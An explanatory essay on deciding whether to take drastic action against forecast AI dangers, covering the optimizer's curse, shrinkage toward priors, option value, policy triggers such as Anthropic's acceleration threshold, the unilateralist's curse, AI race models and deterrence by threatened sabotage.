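James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. If three options are equally good and the errors in their estimates follow a bell curve, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical size of an error). With 30 options, it is too high by about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

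The optimizer's curse is weaker when one option is truly better than the others. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the average disappointment at 0.54 standard deviations when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and at 0.21 when they are two apart. Their original paper on overoptimistic estimates had understated the problem, giving 0.22 and 0.05, because of a simulation error that a consultant spotted.

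Choosing the option with the highest estimate may still be the right decision. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician explains that the curse is expecting too much from that choice. The choice is more likely to be bad when some estimates are much less reliable than others. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box had a reliable label of 50. The labels on the other nine ranged from 36 to 60, but each could be wrong by almost 20. The box marked 60 looked best, but all nine contained 45 coins. Similarly, an untested drastic action with a very high estimate may turn out worse than an option with a lower but more reliable one.

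Lists of dangers have the same problem. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, titotal (2026) simulated a researcher who ranks 100 threats by their chance of wiping out humanity. Most of the threats were extremely unlikely to do so, and about two-thirds of the researcher's estimates were within a factor of 100 of the truth. In the median run, the estimate for the top-ranked threat was 60,000 times too high. In one run, the researcher gave the top threat a probability of 6.64% when the true figure was 0.00002%.

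That factor depends heavily on the assumptions, as titotal acknowledges. A critic pointed out that the simulation contains almost no threats that are truly likely, and that the simulated researcher never learns from evidence. Both criticisms matter for AI, since forecasters can observe its progress and have repeatedly underestimated it. The simulation is still a good reason to distrust a danger's high ranking when only rough guesses support it.

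### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move every estimate towards a prior, which is what one would have believed without that estimate. Less reliable estimates should move further. Holden Karnofsky defended the same idea in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He observed that most people would prefer a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars to one with three reviews averaging 5.

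The website BeerAdvocate made this correction by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all with the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66)/13, or about 3.97, while a beer with two hundred reviews averaging 4.75 scores about 4.70.

Karnofsky also used a version for estimates without a number of reviews. If the prior and the estimate's errors both follow bell curves, the best guess is an average of the two, with each weighted by 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone claims that an act is worth X, but the claim is so rough that its standard deviation is also X. The weights are 1 for the prior and 1/X² for the claim, so the best guess is

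(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²)/(1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1).

The result is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10, and about 0.01 when X is 100. Under these assumptions, beyond a certain point, a bigger claim with no better evidence should count for less.

The 0.39 in the worked case is also a weighted average, with a weight of 0.4 on the argument's 0.9 and 0.6 on the fallback of 0.05. This average already accounts for doubts about the argument, so someone who has used it should not lower the result again for the same doubts.

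The most serious limit of shrinking is that the result depends on the choice of prior. Karnofsky noted that BeerAdvocate gave no formal justification for using ten imaginary reviews, and he recalled that its rankings changed dramatically when it switched to a weaker prior. For a forecast of imminent change, a person could base the prior on the long record of failed prophecies, the history of technologies such as electricity, or the recent forecasts that underestimated AI. These give very different priors, and in the worked case a change from 0.05 to just over 0.15 is enough to favor the drastic act again.

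The bell curve is another weakness, because it assigns almost no probability to extreme values. Before 1945, the largest bombs held only a few tons of explosive, while the Hiroshima bomb was equivalent to about 15,000 tons. A bell curve fitted to earlier bombs would have almost ruled it out. If the prior gives extreme values more probability, a larger claim can still count for more than a smaller one, even when its evidence is just as rough.

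Some people use a simpler rule. A passage quoted in the discussion of *The best cause will disappoint you* recommends "regression to normality", which means demanding more of an argument the stranger the action it supports. *Effective altruism's implicit epistemology* describes a related habit of treating a conclusion that is both speculative and fanatical as a sign of a mistake. Either rule is a good reason to recheck an argument for drastic action. But the strangeness of an air strike isn't evidence about when a technology will arrive, so it shouldn't lower anyone's confidence in the forecast.

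### Disagreement among informed people

If a well-informed person has examined the argument for a forecast and rejects it, at least one side has probably made a mistake. Philosophers disagree about how much this should worry a confident person. In an example from David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each calculate an equal share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident. *Meditations on Beliefs Formed Arbitrarily* (Schoenfield 2023) mentions the opposing view that someone who got things right can rationally stay confident. This view doesn't help the friends much, because whichever of them is wrong feels just as sure.

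Forecasters differ in their evidence and skill more than the friends do, so they needn't always give each other's views the same weight as their own. Suppose a forecaster with a credence of 0.8 meets an informed critic with a credence of 0.05. Weighting the two equally gives 0.425, and the measured step is best. If the forecaster gives their own view twice the weight of the critic's, the result is 0.55 and the drastic act is best.

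A forecaster who gives their own judgment more weight than a critic's needs a reason that doesn't depend on the disputed argument, such as a better record on similar questions or evidence the critic hasn't seen. Otherwise, the forecaster could dismiss every critic for disagreeing.

Counting how many people accept or reject the argument can also mislead. A hundred people who learned it from the same essay provide fewer than a hundred independent checks on it. People who make a career of studying a danger were often worried about it to begin with, and many who dismiss it have never read the best case for taking it seriously. The most informative critics understand the argument well and can say which step they reject.

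Suppose a forecaster in the worked case begins with a credence of 0.9 in the argument, which gives an overall credence of 0.815. They then learn that about half of the people who have carefully studied the argument reject it, so they lower their credence in it to 0.5, and their overall credence falls to 0.475. The drastic act still has the lower expected loss, but the margin is small (337.5 against 342.5), so even a slight underestimate of its harm would reverse the choice.

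A confident sceptic should also revise their credence. If they start at 0.01 and give equal weight to the view of an informed person whose credence is 0.5, they end up at about 0.26, where the measured step is clearly better than carrying on.

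## Is it better to wait for more evidence?

So far, everyone in the worked case has had to choose today. In practice, they could often put off the drastic act until they know more. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry, in a separate paper, worked out when waiting is worthwhile by studying the development of wild land. Engineers can postpone flooding a valley for a dam, but they can't restore the valley once they have flooded it. If people will soon know more about what the valley is worth, building now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. A dam may therefore be worth postponing even if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs.

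Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. It exists even for someone who cares only about the average result and not about risk.

### How much a delay may cost

In the worked case with a credence of 0.6, and leaving out the measured step, the drastic act has an expected loss of 100 + 0.6 × 500, or 400, and carrying on has an expected loss of 600. If a decisive signal will soon show whether the forecast is right, someone who waits for it incurs the act's loss of 100 only if the danger is real. If the act also works as well later as it does now, waiting has an expected loss of 0.6 × (100 + 500), or 360. This is 40 less than acting now, because waiting avoids the loss of 100 in the 0.4 chance of a false alarm.

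Delay usually makes an act less effective, perhaps because the dangerous project spreads to more sites. Let e′ be the effectiveness of the delayed act. Waiting then has an expected loss of p[C + (1 − e′)L], while acting now has one of C + p(1 − e)L, so waiting is better when

e′ > e − (1 − p)C/(pL).

At a credence of 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.5 − 40/600, or about 0.43. If the act's effectiveness falls by 10% a year, it reaches that level in about 16 months. A decisive signal is worth waiting for if it will arrive sooner than that.

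| Credence in the forecast | Saved by a decisive signal if delay does no harm | Effectiveness the delayed act must keep |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 70 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 0.48 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.49 |

People who are nearly sure of the forecast have little to learn by waiting, so they should accept almost no loss of effectiveness. Waiting is easier to justify when the act is more harmful. If it does 200 units of harm instead of 100, the delayed act needs an effectiveness of only 0.37 at a credence of 0.6. A larger threatened loss makes waiting harder to justify. With a loss of 10,000 and the harm still at 100, the required effectiveness is 0.493, because even a slight drop in effectiveness then does more damage than a false alarm.

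Few signals are decisive. If the signal is right 90% of the time, whether or not the danger is real, and delay does no harm, waiting saves only 12, compared with 40 for a decisive signal. If the signal is right 80% of the time, waiting saves nothing. An all-clear would lower the credence from 0.6 to 0.27, which is still above the 0.20 threshold for drastic action, so the same person would act after either result. Information is valuable only if it could change the decision, which in this case requires a signal that is right at least 86% of the time.

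Economists use the term "option value" for two different quantities. Suppose the delayed act has an effectiveness of 0.45. The expected loss is then 390 for someone who waits for the decisive signal, and 430 for someone who waits, learns nothing and acts anyway. Environmental economists call the difference of 40 quasi-option value. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that it measures the value of learning once one has decided to wait, whereas the option value in investment theory measures the net value of waiting. Acting immediately has an expected loss of 400, so the delay itself adds 30 to the expected loss. The net value of waiting is therefore 10, and citing the 40 as the case for waiting leaves out the loss from delay.

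*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that quasi-option value can't exceed the value of the information in the decision as a whole. It also shows that some of the theory's conclusions change when people can develop part of the land instead of all or none of it. This matters for AI too, because few real choices are between a complete halt and doing nothing.

### When carrying on can't be undone either

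The valley is an easy case because only one choice is permanent. An air strike can't be undone, but neither can letting a project continue until its machine escapes. The OECD notes that the benefits at stake may be irreversible, and so may the cost of a policy, as when a firm buys equipment that has only one use. Telling people to keep their options open doesn't help if each choice closes off something. They have to estimate which loss would be worse and how soon it would become permanent.

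The evidence may also come too late. Suppose the signal is decisive and acting after it arrives works as well as acting now, but the catastrophe may happen first. At a credence of 0.6, waiting is better than acting now only if the signal has at least about an 83% chance of arriving in time. At a credence of 0.3, a chance of about 42% is enough.

How early the evidence comes depends on what it is about. People can watch a machine's abilities improve for years, but they may not get conclusive evidence that it will cause a catastrophe until the catastrophe happens. Early evidence can still be useful. Suppose the credence of 0.6 is the product of a 0.75 chance that the capability arrives soon and a 0.8 chance that it then brings the loss. If delay does no harm, a signal that settles only whether the capability arrives soon saves 25, compared with 40 for a signal that settles both questions.

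A quiet year is also evidence if a real danger would probably have produced visible signs by then. If the chance of such signs was 50%, a year without them lowers the credence that the danger is real from 0.6 to 0.43. If the chance was only 10%, the credence falls to 0.57. People who fear a sudden disaster without warning can therefore reasonably stay worried after several quiet years, but they also have to admit that their forecast is hard to test.

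Option value also counts against releasing an untested machine, since its makers can release it later but may never be able to recall it. In Bostrom's basic timing model, waiting is worthwhile because the machine becomes safer on a known schedule. The chance of discovering that it should never be released is a further reason to wait. But the people who die in the meantime are also an irreversible loss, as advocates of haste can point out, so how much waiting is justified depends on how quickly the tests produce useful results.

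### Slowing a technology while learning about it

Governments can also limit how fast people adopt a technology. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector decides when to adopt a technology that raises productivity faster than the old one but may be harmful, and society learns about the harm over time. The paper finds that adoption should be gradual and should usually speed up.

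The reason is clearest from a condition in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024). In simplified form, a sector should adopt the technology once the extra output it would gain this year is greater than

μ × λ × η × D.

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which the harm would appear if the technology is harmful, η is the chance that the sector could not then return to the old technology, and D is the loss from being stuck with the new one.

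Suppose, with invented numbers, that μ is 0.5, λ is 0.1, η is 0.5 and D is 60. The product of the four is 1.5, so a sector that would gain 1 a year should wait. If nothing else changes, about seven years without trouble lower μ to 1/3 and the product to 1, and the sector should then adopt. A sector with a D of less than 40 should adopt immediately. Low-risk uses come first, and riskier ones follow if nothing goes wrong.

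Acemoglu and Lensman find that if a technology's potential harm is large and proportional to its productivity, society should adopt it more slowly the faster it improves. Faster growth makes the technology more useful, but it also makes being stuck with a harmful version much worse, because the harm grows every year. Without regulation, firms adopt too early when other people bear part of the harm. A rule that treats every sector alike helps, but it usually can't correct this fully because the harm differs from one sector to another.

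The case for delay depends on the assumptions that sectors may be unable to go back to the old technology and that society learns about the harm at the same rate however few sectors use the new one. If sectors can always go back, η is zero, so the product is zero and they should adopt the new technology as soon as it is better than the old one.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, has questioned the second assumption. If regulators learn about a technology's harms mainly by watching people use it, restricting its use also delays the evidence. Faster adoption may then be better, because problems appear sooner and regulators can respond to them. The argument is stronger if people can stop using the technology. In a related paper on how to regulate competing lines of research, Gans finds that rules applied after the event, particularly making firms liable for damage, often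 work better than restrictions imposed beforehand, but that the best approach depends on how large the harm could be compared with the benefits.

Gans's assumption fits a faulty hiring program well. The program's mistakes appear only when employers use it, they harm a limited number of people, and the employer can switch it off and pay compensation. The assumption is a poor fit for a machine that might kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake or claim compensation. Many harms fall between these cases, and a regulator might reasonably encourage schools and offices to use today's systems while holding back the most powerful new ones.

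Both economists' arguments are about how quickly firms should adopt a technology. They have little bearing on the danger that a system could cause harm inside the laboratory that built it, before any sector has adopted it. At most, they support a slower or faster rollout.

### Preparing now and acting on a trigger

Governments can improve their chances by preparing to act before they know whether they will need to. Suppose that in the worked case, at a credence of 0.6, a government waits unprepared for a decisive signal, and its delayed act has an effectiveness of only 0.35. The expected loss from waiting would be 450, so acting now, at 400, would be better. If spending 10 on inspectors and legal powers raised the delayed act's effectiveness to 0.48, preparing and then waiting would reduce the expected loss to 382. If the forecast is wrong, the government wastes the 10, but this is much less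 than the 100 it would waste by acting now.

*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, recommends this kind of preparation for AI. They argue that governments should now build the capacity to regulate, because acting too early may lock in badly designed rules and acting too late may leave them unable to regulate the technology at all. The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, among others, have backed a similar joint statement, reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, which says that society may need "the option to buy time".

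Preparation is more useful if people decide in advance what evidence would make them change course. Sarma and colleagues propose triggers that anyone can observe. For example, they say governments should revise plans that assume human-level AI is far off if AI systems can complete software projects that take several weeks on their own, or if AI does more than half of AI research.

They would also tie different policies to different evidence. Security measures should respond to what a system can do in tests, before anyone sells it, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists. Help for displaced workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages, but governments need years to fund and legislate this help, so they have to start before the jobs disappear. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts, since stopping and restarting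 it is expensive.

Sarma and colleagues advise against trip wires that automatically set off a fixed response. They intend their triggers to start a reassessment instead. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were expected to stay difficult for years, yet no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. People find it hard to specify the right milestone in advance and argue about what it means once it is reached, and the best response depends on circumstances they could not foresee.

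Promising only to reconsider when a trigger is met is good advice for an air strike, which nobody should order because a test score passed a threshold. It may be too cautious for cheap, reversible measures, because officials can keep reconsidering while those measures become less effective. They could instead agree that some steps, such as extra inspections, will begin automatically when a trigger is met, and leave anything drastic for a fresh decision.

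### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic has already announced that it met a trigger in its safety policy on the basis of a forecast. The trigger is a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company can meet it in two ways. A model might be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company's models might begin to improve at twice the normal pace. In the second case, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the change, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

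The second test applies if Anthropic will "observe or expect" the doubling. On 10 November 2026, the company stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

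One good reason to act on an expectation is that by the time tests show that models are improving faster, the research that produced those models is over. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had sometimes recognised an acceleration only after it had happened.

In the worked case, acting on an early, less reliable warning can be better than waiting for conclusive observations. Suppose a forecast is right 90% of the time and comes early enough for the act to keep its effectiveness of 0.5. At a credence of 0.6, waiting for that forecast has an expected loss of 388. Waiting for conclusive observations has an expected loss of 420 if the act's effectiveness falls to 0.4 by then. The longer wait is better only if the act would still have an effectiveness above about 0.45. This comparison favors the forecast only if it really is right about 90% of the time.

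Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic's forecast is that reliable. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration the company expects from them and when. METR had access to internal data but could not publish the company's forecasts for future models, because Anthropic feared that confidential information could help competitors. That concern may be sincere, but it leaves the public to decide whether to trust the announcement without seeing the evidence.

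According to Zinner, Anthropic's policy calls for the company to respond to the trigger by recording its critical AI development work, using AI to watch for threats from people and from AI systems, and doing more research on security and on whether its models behave as intended. These measured steps suit a trigger that may be a false alarm. The policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following those on its own.

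A related policy was not due until two months after Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company plans a framework on the pace of AI development in general, because policies against deploying dangerous models may not be enough without one. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause in general release protects the public from new models, but it doesn't by itself stop the company from using them for the research that drives the acceleration.

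### How triggers fail

People who set a trigger for themselves can move it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes how the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons have changed since the previous report. Anthropic's (2026) list of policy versions includes three that took effect between 29 April and 8 July. A company may have a good reason to change a threshold, since the first version may have measured the wrong thing. But a company under commercial pressure will more easily think of reasons to loosen a threshold it is about to cross. Publishing each change, as Anthropic does, helps outsiders notice this, but requiring an independent body to approve the change would protect them better.

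People can also miss a trigger even when they are looking for it. In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's later assessment that Anthropic had crossed it, four days before the company announced this.

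These informed people disagreed about a threshold defined by an exact number. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either the old pace or the new one, so under a firm rule to act at 2, the decision would have depended largely on measurement error. A company could reduce this problem by starting some precautions at 1.5 and adding others as the estimate rises.

Setting the trigger at the point where the danger begins is a dangerous mistake because it leaves no time to respond. Suppose systems become dangerous when they can complete tasks that take a person 400 hours, and the length of task they can manage doubles every four months, as METR had found. If a government needs a year to detect the change, agree on a response and carry it out, the length will double three times in the meantime, so the trigger has to be 50 hours. At that point, nobody will know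 whether progress will continue to 400 hours or whether systems that reach it will be as dangerous as people fear. The trigger should therefore set off inspections or a temporary pause rather than an air strike.

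## Does it matter who decides, and how others respond?

The worked case has so far had only one decision-maker, but several governments or laboratories may be watching for the same danger, and any of them may be able to act without asking the others. The chance of a mistaken drastic act then depends partly on how many parties could carry it out, even if each reasons carefully.

### The unilateralist's curse

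Suppose a drastic act would do more harm than good, and five parties could each perform it. All five want what is best for everyone, but each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the act is worthwhile. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 41%. With twenty such parties, that chance would be about 88%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this effect. In the paper's model, each party estimates the act's value with a random error, and the act takes place if any one estimate is above zero. If the errors follow a bell curve and the true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single party acts mistakenly 16% of the time, and a group of four does so about half the time, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased.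 One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia for hunting in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, and it took only one who thought a few rabbits would do little harm.

The optimizer's curse affects a planner who picks the option with the highest of several estimates. Here the party with the highest estimate decides for everyone, even though no planner compares the estimates. The same effect applies to hasty releases. If five laboratories could each release an untested machine, the one most confident of its safety would probably release it first.

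To see how the proposed remedies work, suppose five parties in the worked case begin with a credence of 0.3 in the forecast. Each privately studies evidence that points the right way 90% of the time. If a party's evidence points to danger, it raises its credence to 0.79 and favours the drastic act. Otherwise, it lowers its credence to 0.045 and favours the measured step.

The parties can remedy this by sharing their evidence and reasoning. In this example, if they pool everything, their joint credence is high enough to justify the drastic act only when at least three of the five have seen signs of danger. But sharing takes time, the parties may not know who the others are, and the information itself is sometimes dangerous.

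A party can also adjust its own estimate without talking to anyone. Sensible bidders at an auction offer less than they think the item is worth, because the winner is usually whoever overestimated its value the most. Similarly, a party that sees danger should notice that its decision makes a difference only if the other four saw none, since otherwise one of them would act anyway. In that case, the right credence is about 0.0006 instead of 0.79. Even one equally reliable party that saw no danger would lower the credence from 0.79 to 0.3, where the measured step is best.

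But if all five reasoned this way, nobody would act even when all of them had seen danger. The full version of the remedy avoids this by having each party demand stronger evidence as the group grows. When the act's true value and the errors both follow a standard bell curve around zero, one party alone should act on any estimate above 0. Two parties should each require an estimate above 0.54, and four should each require one above 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do such calculations in practice.

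They therefore also suggest that a party defer to the group when deciding what to do, while remaining free to hold its own beliefs. It could follow existing laws and customs, or abide by a majority vote. If a vote is impossible, it could act only if it thinks the majority would approve. The table shows how much the decision rule matters in the example.

| Who decides | Chance of the drastic act if there is no danger | Chance of it if the danger is real |
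|---|---:|---:|
| Any one of the five can act | 41% | over 99.9% |
| The majority decides | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 59% |

Scientists have deferred to a group decision before. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers. The suspension lasted until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975.

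Who gets a vote also matters. A vote limited to those able to act is biased towards action, because it leaves out parties who long ago judged the act unwise and so never developed the means. For instance, a vote among the laboratories trying to build a superintelligence would exclude everyone who thought it too dangerous to attempt, as well as the billions of other people it would affect.

### Vetoes, shared errors and dissenters

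The curse reverses when any one party can block a good act. If each of five parties has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing it, the chance that somebody blocks it is again 41%. Bostrom and colleagues mention treaties that every signatory must ratify. A negotiated slowdown may likewise need the agreement of every leading developer, in which case the one that sees the least danger can prevent it. The same five governments could therefore be too likely to bomb a data centre and also too unlikely to negotiate a pause.

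Errors are also often shared. If all five parties rely on the same essay, they will all be wrong whenever the essay is. The chance of a mistaken act is then 10% however many of them can act, so the curse disappears. But a majority vote is also wrong 10% of the time instead of 0.9%, so voting no longer helps.

A more troubling objection is that someone who is right can stay silent out of deference. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember mavericks whose actions turned out well more readily than those who did harm, and that a vote including the wider public might have supported Ellsberg. They concede that where people are already too obedient, more deference would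 make things worse.

Their model assumes that everyone's estimate is equally reliable and aims at the common good. Officials with careers to protect may not fit that description, and a dissenter may have evidence that the others lack. That is a good reason to let dissenters speak, but not to let them act alone. A leak like Ellsberg's lets more people judge the question, while an air strike settles it for them. This difference disappears when the information itself could be used to kill people, such as instructions for making a deadly virus.

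### Judging one's own exception

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, argued that some errors of judgment are systematic. He suggested that people evolved to seize power while sincerely believing they were doing it for everyone's good, because ancestors who behaved this way left more descendants. If so, a person's feeling that an emergency entitles them to break the rules is weak evidence that it does. Yudkowsky wanted people to follow a rule of not cheating to gain power "even when it would provide a net benefit to the tribe". If the rule allowed exceptions when the benefit was real, everyone tempted to break it would be sure that their case qualified.

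The size of this effect depends on how often people feel entitled to act when they are not. In the example above, a party that saw danger raised its credence in it from 0.3 to 0.79, because it would have seen danger only 10% of the time when there was none. Suppose instead that the party stands to gain from the drastic act and would find the evidence alarming 60% of the time even if there were no danger. The same alarm should then raise its credence only to 0.39, and the measured step is best.

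Yudkowsky's evolutionary explanation is a conjecture, and he gives no data for it. But the argument only requires that people judge the exceptions they make for themselves too leniently, whatever the cause.

This argument needs limits, because without them it would rule out breaking a neighbour's window to rescue a child from a fire. The rescuer gains nothing from breaking the window, and anyone passing by can see the flames. The argument is much stronger against an act that brings the actor power or money and rests on evidence that only the actor has judged. A laboratory that skips safety tests to launch before its rivals fits this description, and so may a government that destroys a rival's computers.

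Self-interest can also favour obeying the rules. An executive with valuable shares may find it easy to conclude that an alarming forecast is too speculative to justify stopping work. Self-interest is therefore a reason to distrust any convenient conclusion, including that no action is needed.

Yudkowsky accepts that his prohibition has limits. He notes that every legal system tolerates some wrongful convictions to punish the guilty. He adds that creatures biased against their own interests would need the opposite rule, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen. He treats the prohibition as a tool for imperfect minds, justified because people who follow it get better results. His argument therefore leaves open whether a drastic act could be right, but it suggests that the person who would carry out the act shouldn't be the only judge. His later proposal for air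 strikes partly meets this condition, since he addressed it to governments acting under an agreement, but the people who run governments have imperfect minds too.

### "If we do not build it, someone worse will"

Even developers who distrust their own motives may think restraint is pointless, because a less careful rival would build the machine instead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman show in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) how this reasoning can leave every competitor worse off.

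In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

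Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities that are random numbers between 0 and 1, unknown to both. If both choose complete safety, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. But if one lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 60% and its expected payoff to 0.54, while the other team's expected payoff falls to about 0.40. The other team then has a reason to cut its own precautions, and so on.

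The cuts stop when a further one would add as much risk as it is worth. Suppose there are n teams with capabilities between 0 and μ. A small cut ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/n. The gain and the loss are equal when

s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if this is above 1. For the two teams it gives a safety level of 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. Neither has misjudged its own situation, since each would do still worse by changing course alone.

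The chance of disaster rises to 80% with five teams. It falls to zero with two teams and an enmity of 0.5, so making a rival's victory less frightening can help as much as any technical precaution. If the two hostile teams know their own capabilities, or each other's, the chance rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that is behind, or only just ahead, has more reason to take risks.

The teams in this model cannot stop racing, and when enmity is 1, a disaster is no worse for them than losing. Changing those assumptions shows when the argument about a worse rival is correct. Suppose a state values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's at 0 and a catastrophe at −C, and the rival will build the machine regardless. If the risk of catastrophe is 15% whoever builds it, the state may as well join the race, because staying out doesn't make anyone safer. Now suppose that competition raises the risk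 to 30% and gives the state an even chance of winning. Joining is then worth 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.3C, and staying out is worth −0.15C. Staying out is better if C is above about 2.3, meaning that the drop from defeat to catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as large as the drop from victory to defeat. Most people who expect a catastrophe to mean extinction would agree that it is that large.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar choice between two states that can either race or pause. When the states are nearly level and fear each other more than a catastrophe, both race, and each is right that the other would build the machine anyway. If they fear a catastrophe more, each would pause if it expected the other to, so the belief that the other will race can be self-fulfilling. A state with a clear lead may prefer to pause even while the other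 keeps racing. If both fear a catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does.

The paper also argues that fear of a catastrophe is growing, which would make a joint pause more likely. Its evidence is mostly open letters and opinion polls, which reveal little about the beliefs of the leaders who would make the decision. Two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

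Whether a rival is racing is a factual question. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think China does not yet seem bent on reaching superintelligence first. On the other side, Roussel and colleagues cite a think tank that points to the head of Alibaba, who has announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. A company's roadmap is weak evidence of a government's intentions, and American officials who treat it as proof of a race may provoke one.

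The belief that being first brings a decisive advantage also affects how people make decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought the first to have AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those procedures require several people to agree before anyone acts, so bypassing them brings back the unilateralist's curse.

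### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way for states to restrain one another. Each would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to giving its owner control of a superintelligence. The sabotage would start with covert interference and could escalate to missile strikes on data centres. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war.

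The analogy is weak in one important respect. Suppose a nuclear first strike has a probability π of destroying the enemy's weapons, and failure brings retaliation with a loss of D. Leaving aside losses from the attack itself, the strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than (1 − π)D/π. If π is 0.1, the prize has to be nine times as large as the loss from retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses this kind of formula to show that a state that can reliably strike back can safely wait. Under the paper's assumptions, a state that loses the race to AGI has no comparable chance to respond, so waiting isn't safe. MAIM therefore relies on attacking before the rival finishes, which requires knowing how close the rival is.

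Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that states can tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence. They might also miss a new algorithm that needs few chips, just as American officials were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model.

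Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the rival is about to succeed, and an intelligence service judges correctly 90% of the time. When it reports danger, it is right only about 32% of the time. At that probability, the measured step is the best option in the worked case. Over ten years in which the rival is never about to succeed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 65%. If two states watch each other for that long, the chance that at least one has a false alarm is 88%.

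Fear of being attacked adds to the danger. Suppose a state loses 200 if it attacks first, which prevents the rival's attack, 300 if it is attacked, and nothing if there is peace. The state should attack if it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so. The rival can make the same calculation, so when one state seems nervous, the other becomes more nervous. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, warns that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

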